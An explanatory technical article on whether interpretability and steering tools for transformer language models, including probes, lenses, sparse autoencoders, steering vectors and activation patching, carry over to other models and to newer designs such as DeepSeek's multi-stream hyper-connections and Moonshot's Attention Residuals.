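# Do interpretability and steering tools transfer across neural network architectures?

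## What are interpretability and steering tools, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. It uses *white-box tools*, which read or change a model's internal activations or weights, whereas ordinary testing uses only inputs and outputs. Some of these tools only read, while others steer the model by changing numbers inside it as it runs, which changes its behaviour without retraining. Researchers developed most of these tools on dense transformer language models, and many newer models depart from that design. How much of the toolkit transfers to them is an open question, and it depends on the tool and on exactly what one wants to transfer.

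### Inside a dense transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which were introduced in 2017 and consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A transformer is *dense* when it uses all of its weights to process every token.

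Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The model keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. These running vectors are called the *residual stream*. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) draws the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. The numbers in the cells are *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input, while the weights stay fixed.

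A layer does two things. Its *attention heads* carry information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including that token, takes the weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Its *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies again. Since both parts only add, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum,

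$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ contributed. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. Each row of this matrix belongs to one token of the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with the stream is the token's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

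Much of the toolkit relies on that sum. If every component only adds to a shared vector, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution, replace it with another, or add a new one.

### Tools that read

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Researchers collect activations $h$ from texts that have the property (true statements, say) and from texts that lack it, then fit a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

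$$\sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second; $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Developers can use a probe as a cheap monitor that runs alongside the model.

The *logit lens* needs no labels. It applies the model's final readout early, to the stream at an intermediate layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where norm is the rescaling step. The result is the next-token prediction the model would give if it stopped at that layer, so a researcher can watch a prediction take shape on the way up. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. In early layers they do not, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the readouts there are uninterpretable. The *tuned lens* repairs this with a learned correction for each layer, putting $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$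 in place of $h_\ell$. The newer Jacobian lens, which the same paper introduces, uses $J_\ell h_\ell$, where the matrix $J_\ell$ is the effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

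$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss punishes a poor reconstruction and the second punishes having many features active at once. The features arrive without names: a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it stands for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, count that step among the weaknesses of SAEs, along with unpredictable gaps in coverage. Their natural-language autoencoder trains one copy of the target model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can invent particulars,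 such as a king whom the text never mentions.

### Tools that change and trace

The commonest recipe for a *steering vector* takes the average activation $\mu_1$ over texts that show a behaviour and the average $\mu_0$ over texts that do not. The steering vector is the difference, and the engineer adds a multiple of it at run time:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\mu.$$

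A good probe direction may not steer well, though people do reuse probes for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A probe does better if it discounts directions along which examples within a class vary widely, which tilts it away from $\Delta\mu$ towards $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ measures that within-class spread. The tilt helps tell the classes apart but doesn't help move an activation from one class's region to the other's.

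*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run, $h' = h_{\text{other}}$, and measures how the output changes. Researchers mainly use it to test whether the model relies on something that a lens or probe can read. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu use the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the Dallas token, the Jacobian lens ranks *Texas* highly from layer 6, and swapping the Texas direction for the California direction at layer 21 changes the answer from *Austin* to *Sacramento*. Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state or country was also readable at the answer position, but the model did not use it there, a difference that a lens alone could not have shown.

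Patching also shows at which layer information moves between tokens. Zahedi and colleagues took a prompt about the capital of Russia and replaced the cell at "Russia" with the matching cell from the same prompt about Japan. When they did this at layers up to 21, the model answered *Tokyo*. From layer 22 on, it answered *Moscow*, because the information about Russia had already moved to later tokens.

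With enough such tests, a researcher can map a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The map is a claim about how the network produces that behaviour, and other researchers can check it by removing or replacing parts of the circuit.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with unembedding rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). With one position and no rescaling, the score of A is the first number and the score of B is the second.

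| Step | Stream | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Layer one adds (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Layer two adds (0, 1) | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 2 |

The output is B. The logit lens after layer one gives A, which is correct for the stream at that point but does not match the output. Deleting layer one's contribution leaves a final stream of (1, 1), a tie, and deleting layer two's leaves (1.5, 1), so A wins. The output is B only when both layers contribute, so together they are the circuit for B.

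Adding the steering vector (1, 0) after layer one changes the stream to (2.5, 1). Layer two then takes it to (2.5, 2), and the output changes back to A. This works only because layer two adds (0, 1) whatever its input, whereas in a trained network, what a layer adds depends on its input. If the larger first number caused layer two to add (0, 2) instead, the stream would end at (2.5, 3) and the output would stay B, even though a lens applied right after steering would show A far ahead.

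### What can transfer

Suppose a second network behaves just like this one but stores A in the second number and B in the first. Its stream starts at (0, 1), its layers add (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), and it ends at (2, 1.5), which again gives B. Adding the old steering vector (1, 0) gives (3, 1.5), which strengthens B, the opposite of its effect on the first network. Repeating the original recipe on the new network still works, because it produces a vector along (0, 1), and adding that gives (2, 2.5) and hence A. In both networks, A leads after layer one and B overtakes it in layer two.

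"Transfer" can therefore mean three things. *Tool transfer* means that a finished tool, such as a probe or vector already fitted to one model, works on another. *Method transfer* means that the procedure for building the tool works when repeated on the other model. *Finding transfer* means that a fact discovered with the tool also holds for the other model.

Tool transfer is the most demanding of these, since real networks differ in far more than the order of their coordinates. Having the same dimensions isn't enough for a tool to transfer well. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and streams of 4,096 numbers, but when *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes directly from one to the other on a set of safety tasks, the probes averaged an AUROC of 63.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Expressing both models'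 activations relative to 300 shared anchor examples raised the average to 84.3.

Sadeghi and Becker take another route. They fit a linear map between the activations of model A and model B on neutral text, which needs no labels for the concept in question. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map carries it forward into B. A probe is a scoring rule that expects A's activations, so it has to travel by the reverse map: one translates B's activation into A's coordinates and scores it there. They then measure recovery against the target's own tool. For steering this is the ratio

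$$\rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect in B of the vector carried over from A}}{\text{effect in B of B's own vector}}.$$

For probes, Sadeghi and Becker first subtract chance performance from both scores. If chance is 0.50, B's own probe scores 0.90 and the imported one scores 0.84, recovery is 0.34/0.40, or 85%. Recovery for imported probes was 81–91% in their three models. Imported steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance.

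Recovery alone can overstate how well a tool works, because a large enough push in any direction changes a model's output somehow. Zahedi and colleagues therefore repeated their swaps with a random direction of the same size, and on the fact-lookup tasks at most 1% succeeded. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a stricter control for transfer between models. It fits a map on deliberately mismatched pairs of concepts to test whether the result depends on pairing concepts correctly. Comparing directions by their angle is a poor substitute for such tests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a base model stayed about as accurate on its successors, and that the rotation of the safety direction between models was a poor predictor of whether a probe would still work. That study ran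 no causal test, so it leaves open whether the models use the information the probes read.

A method transfers if the tool, rebuilt for the new model, does what it did on the old one. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), an early example, applied difference-of-means steering, the tuned lens and probing to Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures without standard attention. For the tuned lens, it tested whether predictions become steadily more accurate with depth, as they do in transformers.

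To show that a finding transfers, researchers must rebuild the tool on each model and test the finding again there. Sadeghi and Becker's claim that the best probe is not the best steering direction passed this test, holding in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment) across three model families. Findings about circuits are harder to transfer. The best-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with *Mary*, and its discoverers described it as a set of cooperating attention heads. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies the same task in Mamba, which has no attention heads, so the list of components cannot transfer. The algorithm (find the name that occurs twice, suppress it, output the other) could, but only interventions on Mamba can establish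 that it does.

### What is at stake

The three failures have different consequences. If a finished probe no longer works, its developer can fit a new one, which takes data and computing time. But someone has to notice the failure first, which is hard because the old probe still produces scores. If the recipe fails, researchers have to invent another, perhaps when the new model is already in use. If a finding fails, any safety argument that rests on it fails too.

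Much of the interest in whether these tools transfer comes from a dispute about how hard AI is to control. In "AI is easy to control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and one of their main reasons was that developers have access to a model's internals. They argued that parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments. AI developers, they said, can inspect and modify all of a model, use an optimisation algorithm to calculate the weight changes that produce the desired behaviour, and reset the AI's memory to repeat an experiment as often as they like.

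Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that being able to see every weight is far from understanding the model. If a model outputs "apple" rather than "banana", a satisfying explanation of why might take decades of work. He also held that Pope and Belrose's essay describes current language models and would not apply if the most powerful future AI were trained in a substantially different way. For example, if a system kept editing its own weights as it worked, experiments on yesterday's version might not hold for today's. He added that this would make the essay inapplicable but would not show that such an AI is hard to control.

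In the comments under the post, Belrose said the argument holds as long as developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimisation, even if future AI does not resemble a language model. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought an estimate of decades was too pessimistic and expected a fairly rigorous toolkit in less than a decade, provided the field does not keep switching to architectures that "make all of the previous interpretability work irrelevant".

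Belrose and Sotala are defending different things. Belrose's reply concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. It works on any network through which one can compute derivatives, so developers could still use it after nearly any change of architecture. Sotala has in mind probes, feature dictionaries and circuit maps, and Belrose's reply gives no reason to think these would transfer. A new design therefore gives little reason to abandon optimism based on developers' ability to optimise a network directly, but optimism based on understanding the network depends on the methods and findings transferring.

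*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists transfer beyond transformers that generate text token by token as an open problem. Researchers have developed and tested the methods overwhelmingly on those models. In state-space and recurrent models, it is unclear how to trace causes through a state that the network keeps updating. Many studies measure a model's behaviour by its next token, which works less well for diffusion models because they fill in many positions at once. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and patching can change which ones. However, the survey reports that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to state-space or vision-language models "with varying success", and that some theoretical work suggests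 that transformers share some properties with other networks.

These successes are adaptations, so they are evidence that methods transfer but little evidence that finished tools do. Barez and colleagues recount that circuit analysis began in convolutional networks for images and that sparse autoencoders grew out of sparse-coding research of the 1990s. Some of the toolkit's central ideas have therefore already moved between architectures once, also with much rebuilding.

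How much of a tool must be rebuilt for a new architecture depends on which architectural features the tool relies on. For instance, nearly all of these tools are built for a single residual stream, but some newer architectures have several in parallel.

| Tool | What it assumes about the network | What could strain the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The property is present at a known layer and position, in a form that a simple classifier can read | Information spread over layers, positions or a recurrent state |
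| Logit lens | Intermediate layers share the coordinates of the last one, and the output is a next token | Layers that re-encode the stream; outputs other than text |
| Tuned lens | One fixed correction per layer is enough | A layer that runs many times and does different work each time |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of an activation over many contexts is informative, and single tokens can name the concepts | Words with many senses; concepts without a one-token name |
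| Steering vector | Adding a direction has a similar effect in most contexts, and later layers do not cancel it | Later components that change course in response to the push |
| Sparse autoencoder | Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a stable dictionary | Activations unlike those the dictionary was fitted on |
| Activation patching | Two runs line up part by part, and the rest of the network stays comparable after the swap | Routing that changes when the activation changes |
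| Circuit analysis | The network divides into parts with traceable connections, and some output measures the behaviour | Very many possible pathways; parts with no counterpart in a transformer |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Copies of the target can take in an activation and can write and read text | Networks that do not process language |

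## What do the tools need from the residual stream?

The tools rely on four properties of an ordinary transformer's residual stream. Each token position has one vector, layers change it only by adding to it, its width stays the same from layer to layer, and its coordinates mean roughly the same thing at every layer. Recent designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies, lack some of these properties, and different tools fail depending on which properties are missing.

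The residual stream is a bottleneck because it has a single vector per position. Anything the first ten layers have computed can reach layer eleven only through these vectors. A probe or sparse autoencoder applied to one of them has access to everything later layers will receive from that position, and activation patching can replace all of it at once. If information could also travel by another path, a probe might miss a property that later layers still receive, and a patch might have no effect because the original information would still reach them.

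*CircuitSteer* (2026) notes that steering relies on layers only adding to the residual stream. An injected vector therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Addition also makes *direct logit attribution* possible, which calculates how much each head or MLP contributed to a token's score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the final score is a linear function of the sum of the layer outputs, so it splits into one term per component. Circuit analysis often starts from that split. Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching need only a vector that carries the information, and don't need addition.

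The logit lens needs the residual stream to have a fixed width, because the unembedding matrix only accepts vectors of one length. Reusing a steering vector at another layer also requires this. A tuned lens could handle a change of width by learning a rectangular matrix, and a probe fitted separately at each layer would not be affected.

Shared coordinates are the weakest of the four requirements. Layers do not always share them, which is why the tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. That correction must still be the same for every input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines a lens as something that reads only the residual stream, through a fixed map. The newer designs make both conditions harder to meet.

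### Pre-norm and post-norm

Transformers keep their numbers in range by normalising vectors. A common version, RMSNorm, computes $\text{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot h / r$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the entries and $\gamma$ holds one learned gain per coordinate. Most modern models are *pre-norm*, meaning that each block normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself alone:

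$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(\text{norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(\text{norm}(h_k)).$$

The second equation shows why the logit lens can work. The final readout receives the sum of the stream at layer $\ell$ and all later contributions. A layer that writes in the direction of a token therefore raises that token's score directly. This gives training a simple way to make the intermediate stream readable early, though nothing forces it to be readable. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) considers only pre-norm transformers and describes the lens as exploiting this residual structure.

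The direct path is older than the transformer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) traces it to ResNets, the image-recognition networks that introduced residual connections, and notes that its form stayed the same for a decade while the layers around it changed. Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV also use pre-norm residual blocks, so researchers could try lenses on them without inventing a new readout.

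The original transformer of 2017 was *post-norm*, meaning it normalised the stream itself after each addition, $h_{\ell+1} = \text{norm}(h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell))$. Each later block therefore multiplies the earlier stream by $\gamma/r$. Dividing by $r$ changes only the stream's length, but the gains $\gamma$ stretch some coordinates more than others and so change its direction. A logit lens that ignores the gains could be slightly or badly wrong, depending on their values. However, the gains don't mix coordinates, and a tuned lens can learn the stretching, so post-norm makes the lens less reliable but not useless.

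Post-norm also weakens steering. Suppose each block adds a vector that is orthogonal to the current stream and equal to it in length. Normalisation then divides the stream by $\sqrt{2}$ at each block, and after ten blocks an injected vector has 1/32 of its original length. In a pre-norm model, the injected vector keeps its length while the stream grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that any one layer's share of the stream therefore shrinks with depth. A steering vector of a given length has less effect in a late layer than in an early one, so the engineer has to choose its strength for each layer.

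### Several streams in place of one

*Hyper-connections*, a design from 2024, replace the single stream with $n$ parallel ones. For each token they form a matrix $X$ with one row per stream, and every attention or MLP block updates it by

$$X' = H_{\text{res}}X + h_{\text{post}}\,F(h_{\text{pre}}X).$$

The read weights $h_{\text{pre}}$ blend the streams into one vector of ordinary width, and the block $F$ runs on that blend. The write weights $h_{\text{post}}$ set how much of the result goes to each stream. The *mixer* $H_{\text{res}}$, an $n \times n$ matrix, moves content between the streams. The model recomputes all these weights for each token, partly from the streams. The multiple streams are meant to carry more information between layers without making the layers wider.

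In the original version, nothing limits the mixer, so many mixers in a row can greatly amplify a signal. Xie and colleagues measured amplification by a factor of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose training loss surged at around step 12,000. Their remedy, which DeepSeek published in December 2025, is the *manifold-constrained hyper-connection* (mHC). It makes $H_{\text{res}}$ *doubly stochastic*, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. With mHC and four streams, the 27-billion-parameter model beat a baseline with ordinary residual connections on all eight benchmarks, and training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, also uses mHC with four streams. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the input to each layer keeps its normal width.

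The constraint was meant to stabilise training, but it also restores a running sum. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones, so that $\mathbf{1}^\top X$ adds up the streams. Then

$$\mathbf{1}^\top X' = \mathbf{1}^\top H_{\text{res}}X + (\mathbf{1}^\top h_{\text{post}})\,F(h_{\text{pre}}X) = \mathbf{1}^\top X + c\,F(h_{\text{pre}}X),$$

because the columns of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one. The mixer moves content from one stream to another without changing the total. The sum over streams is a vector of ordinary width, and each block adds its output to it, scaled by $c$, the total of the write weights. Each write weight lies between 0 and 2, so $c$ lies between 0 and 8 when there are four streams.

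In practice the sum is only approximately conserved. DeepSeek's procedure alternately rescales the columns and the rows for 20 rounds, ending with the rows, which leaves the column sums slightly off. This error grew over many layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, and the column sums of the combined mixers reached about 1.6 at worst. A variant called mHC-lite avoids the problem by building its mixers as weighted averages of permutation matrices, whose rows and columns sum to exactly one.

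Even an exact sum of the streams only partly restores the tools' usefulness, because no layer reads that sum. With the two-token vocabulary from the previous section, a model whose two streams are (2, 0) and (0, 1) has the sum (2, 1), so a lens on the sum ranks A above B. But a block that reads the streams with weights 0.1 and 0.9 receives (0.2, 0.9), which ranks B well above A. If the final readout used the same weights, the model would output B. Two states with the same sum can also lead to different outputs, so the sum is not a bottleneck as the single stream was.

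### Where to push and where to read

An engineer steering an mHC model must decide where to add the steering vector $v$. The next block has read weights $p_i$, and the block that has just run has write weights $q_i$.

| Where the engineer adds $v$ | Change in the next block's input | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To stream $j$ only | $p_j v$ | Mixers may spread it; its effect depends on how much later blocks read those streams |
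| To every stream equally | $(\sum_i p_i)\,v$ | Mixers leave it unchanged |
| To each stream in proportion to $q_i$ | $(\sum_i p_i q_i)\,v$ | It follows the same route as the last block's own output |
| To the blended input $h_{\text{pre}}X$ | $v$ | It affects this block only, and later ones only through this block's output |

Adding the same row vector $v$ to every stream comes closest to ordinary steering. Since the rows of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one, $H_{\text{res}}(X + \mathbf{1}v) = H_{\text{res}}X + \mathbf{1}v$, so each mixer leaves the added vector unchanged. Each block also normalises its input, which cancels the overall size of the read weights. The block therefore behaves as if its input were a weighted average of the streams plus $v$. The equivalence is not exact, because the model computes its read, write and mixing weights from the streams, so adding $v$ changes those weights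 too.

A lens requires a similar choice. According to Raschka, who publishes explainers on model architectures, DeepSeek V4 copies each token's embedding into all four streams. After the last block, a separate learned head merges the streams into one vector, which goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding. The obvious lens applies this head at an earlier layer, but the head was trained on final-layer streams and may largely ignore the streams that hold the relevant information in the middle of the network. The alternatives are to decode each stream separately or to decode their sum. In DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, each block computes the read weights for the next one, and the final merge reuses the last set, so a lens at any depth could instead use the weights the model has already computed for that point.

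An informal comparison of three small models shows how much the choice can matter. The models shared a training recipe, but one had an ordinary residual path, one used mHC and one used mHC-lite. On an example prompt, most of the mHC model's four streams decoded to the same word at the last layer, while the mHC-lite streams decoded to different words, including "sofa", "floor" and "end". The lens reached 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22 in the mHC model, layer 31 in the ordinary model and layer 35 in the mHC-lite model, though final accuracy was about 38% in all three. The method transferred in the sense that the lens gave readable words, but a lens on one stream can represent the other streams in the mHC model and be misleading about them in the mHC-lite model.

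Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching are easier to adapt. A researcher can join the four streams end to end into one long vector, which is again a true bottleneck. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, this vector has 16,384 numbers instead of 4,096. The methods transfer, but the tools must be larger, and an existing probe of the old width has no single correct place to attach.

### How trained models use their streams

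If the model relied on only one stream, these choices would matter little. Peng, Rai and colleagues published the first causal tests in *Ablate and Rescue* in March 2026, about three months after mHC was published. No trained mHC model was publicly available, so they trained one with 781 million parameters and four streams.

Their experiment borrows from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and then try to restore the lost function. At a given layer they set two streams to zero and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Then they put one of the two streams back and computed

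$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream restored}}{\text{KL with both removed}}.$$

Streams 0 and 2 were largely interchangeable. After both were removed, restoring stream 0 recovered 81% of the lost performance on average, and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%. Streams 1 and 3 were less equal, since restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%. No pair required both streams to be present for performance to return. Similarity between streams did not predict these results well, since streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar representations but contributed unequally.

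In patching, too, streams 0 and 2 were more sensitive to a changed word in the prompt than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 stayed sensitive into the middle layers. So ablation and patching both transferred once the researchers treated each stream as a separate target. But the model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so Peng and colleagues measured shifts in probability rather than correct answers. In the ablation runs, they also froze the mixing matrices at their values from the undisturbed run, which keeps the two runs comparable but hides any rerouting the model would do in response.

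Three months later, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found a more extreme imbalance in small mHC-lite models. One stream supplied most of each block's input and received most of its output. To locate the interpretable content, they trained a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds all four streams from one shared set of features. From layer 4 onward, most features belonged mainly to the dominant stream. The mixers were close to the identity matrix, which leaves the streams unmixed. Training a medium-sized model with most mixers fixed to the identity slightly lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error), from 26.2 to 25.9.

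The numbering of the streams is arbitrary, because relabeling them and rearranging the weights to match leaves the model's computation unchanged. Stream 2 in one training run may therefore correspond to stream 0 in another, so anyone who builds a tool on one run has to match the streams before using it on the other.

The finding that a single stream dominates, which would have been convenient for interpretability, did not transfer to a large model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, in September 2026, five months after the model's release. The paper measured the routing at 86 sites, one for each attention or MLP block. The effective number of streams at a site is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is stream $i$'s share of the read or write weight. It is 1 when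 one stream has all the weight and 4 when the four streams share it equally. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reads in the first 22 layers, and streams 2 and 3 dominated most reads after that. At 38% of sites, the block read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another.

The streams also held different content. After the first layer, the cosine similarity between them averaged 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. A lens or probe that follows one stream through the whole network would therefore miss much of what the blocks use. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest read or write weights for each token, perplexity rose by at most 2.7%. Keeping only two raised it by 12–14%, and keeping only two write weights also cut the score on grade-school maths problems from 96% to 58%.

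The mixing results are more favorable for the tools. In layers 22–42 the mixers were close to the identity, and replacing them with exact identity matrices raised perplexity by 1.9% and left the average over six benchmarks unchanged. Each late stream is then close to an ordinary residual stream, except that all four share the same blocks. The same replacement in layers 0–21 raised perplexity by 41%, so early mixing matters. But it hardly depends on the token, since using one average matrix per early site raised perplexity by only 0.2% and lowered the benchmark average by a quarter of a point. An analyst could multiply those fixed matrices together to calculate where an early contribution ends up, which restores much of the tracking that circuit analysis needs.

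Models that gain extra streams after training follow a similar pattern. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) wrapped frozen OLMo-2 language models in mHC and trained only the new connections. Some mixers drifted to the identity, and fixing all of them at the identity improved the test loss for every number of streams they tried.

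Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added residual streams to ModernBERT, a text encoder, and trained it for document search. At the start of training, every stream was an exact copy of the original model's stream, so a probe trained on the original model would have worked on any of them. When all streams trained toward the same goals, they stayed highly similar throughout the network. When half trained for word matching and half for matching by meaning, the two groups diverged only in the last layers. How well a single-stream tool transfers therefore depends on both the architecture and how the model acquired its streams.

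Findings about attention heads are less settled. The informal comparison described above also looked for *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it, and *previous-token heads*, which attend one position back. Induction heads kept their usual diagonal attention pattern in the mHC model, so that finding transferred. However, the heads that ablation and path patching identified as previous-token heads had patterns resembling *attention sinks*, positions that draw attention from nearly everywhere in the text. This may mean that mHC changes how such heads work, but the ablation test is open to doubt because it measured predictions on a sentence about Mary and John, which depend on much more than copying from the previous position.

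### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's design removes the running sum altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, proposed in March 2026 that each layer choose how much to take from each earlier layer. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified, the input to layer $\ell$ is

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \frac{\exp(q_\ell^\top\text{norm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp(q_\ell^\top\text{norm}(v_j))},$$

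where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $q_\ell$ is a vector learned for layer $\ell$. An ordinary residual stream is the case in which every weight equals 1. Here the weights sum to 1, and they differ from layer to layer and from token to token.

Although $a_\ell$ resembles a residual stream, only layer $\ell$ uses it, and the next layer computes a new average from the stored outputs. Patching $a_\ell$ therefore leaves the original information available to every later layer, so a patch that has no effect proves little. Adding a steering vector to $a_\ell$ directly steers only layer $\ell$. Adding it to a stored output affects later layers, but each layer gives that output a different weight, and the addition changes the weights because they depend on the stored outputs. A lens would need its own weights for averaging the outputs available so far, perhaps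 those that the final readout would assign to them.

The practical version, Block Attention Residuals, restores part of the old structure. It adds up outputs as usual within each block of layers and applies attention only to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight, counting attention and mixture-of-experts parts separately, so outputs are summed as usual across four transformer layers at a time. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that Moonshot uses Attention Residuals in Kimi K3. According to Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, the released Kimi Linear model has ordinary residual connections and Moonshot tried the new ones in a separate experiment, so the released model is not suitable for testing tools on the new design.

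This architecture may make models easier to interpret, because the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ measure how much a given layer takes from each earlier layer. In an ordinary transformer, researchers have to infer this. These weights are still harder to interpret than attention between words, since they apply to vectors rather than to text that a person can read.

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (June 2026), Javadov tested whether the weights show which sources affect the model's output. He used a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Block Attention Residuals and a task that required looking up the value paired with a key. He removed one group of sources, such as the embedding or the current block's partial sum, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one.

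In the MLP blocks, the current partial sum received 60% of the routing weight and the embedding 23%, but removing the embedding lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.4, while removing the partial sum lowered it by only 1.3. The most recently completed block received 9–10% of the weight across attention and MLP blocks, and removing it had no detectable effect. Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software, which assigned it routing weights by a fixed formula. Those weights were just as easy to read but reflected nothing the model had learned.

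Ablation thus transferred as a method, but reading the weights alone did not reliably show what the model used. The evidence comes from one trained model and 200 synthetic examples, on which the model chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time. A source whose removal has no effect may still carry information that other sources can replace. The experiment also did not test a lens or a steering vector, the tools that depend most on the missing sum.

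## How well do tools transfer between ordinary transformers?

Any claim about the effect of changing architectures needs a baseline from models that share one. A steering vector that loses half its effect on a new architecture might have lost as much between two dense transformers. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for controlling cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model with the same architecture that was trained to reason at length.

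### Fitting a map and carrying a direction

Researchers usually carry tools between models with linear maps, as Sadeghi and Becker did. To fit one, a researcher runs both models on the same unlabelled prompts and records each model's residual stream at one layer. Let $X$ hold the source model's activations, one row per prompt, and $Y$ the target's, both with their averages subtracted. *Ridge regression* then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

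$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so the map does not fit noise. Before fitting the map, *PRISM* (2026) also reduces each model's activations to the few directions along which they vary most.

If the tool is a difference of means $\delta_S$ in the source, its counterpart in the target is $\delta_S W$, rescaled to a suitable length. This requires no labels from the target. Probes fitted in other ways need the reverse map. When Sadeghi and Becker instead transferred probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, recovery fell from 86–91% to between −10% and 17%.

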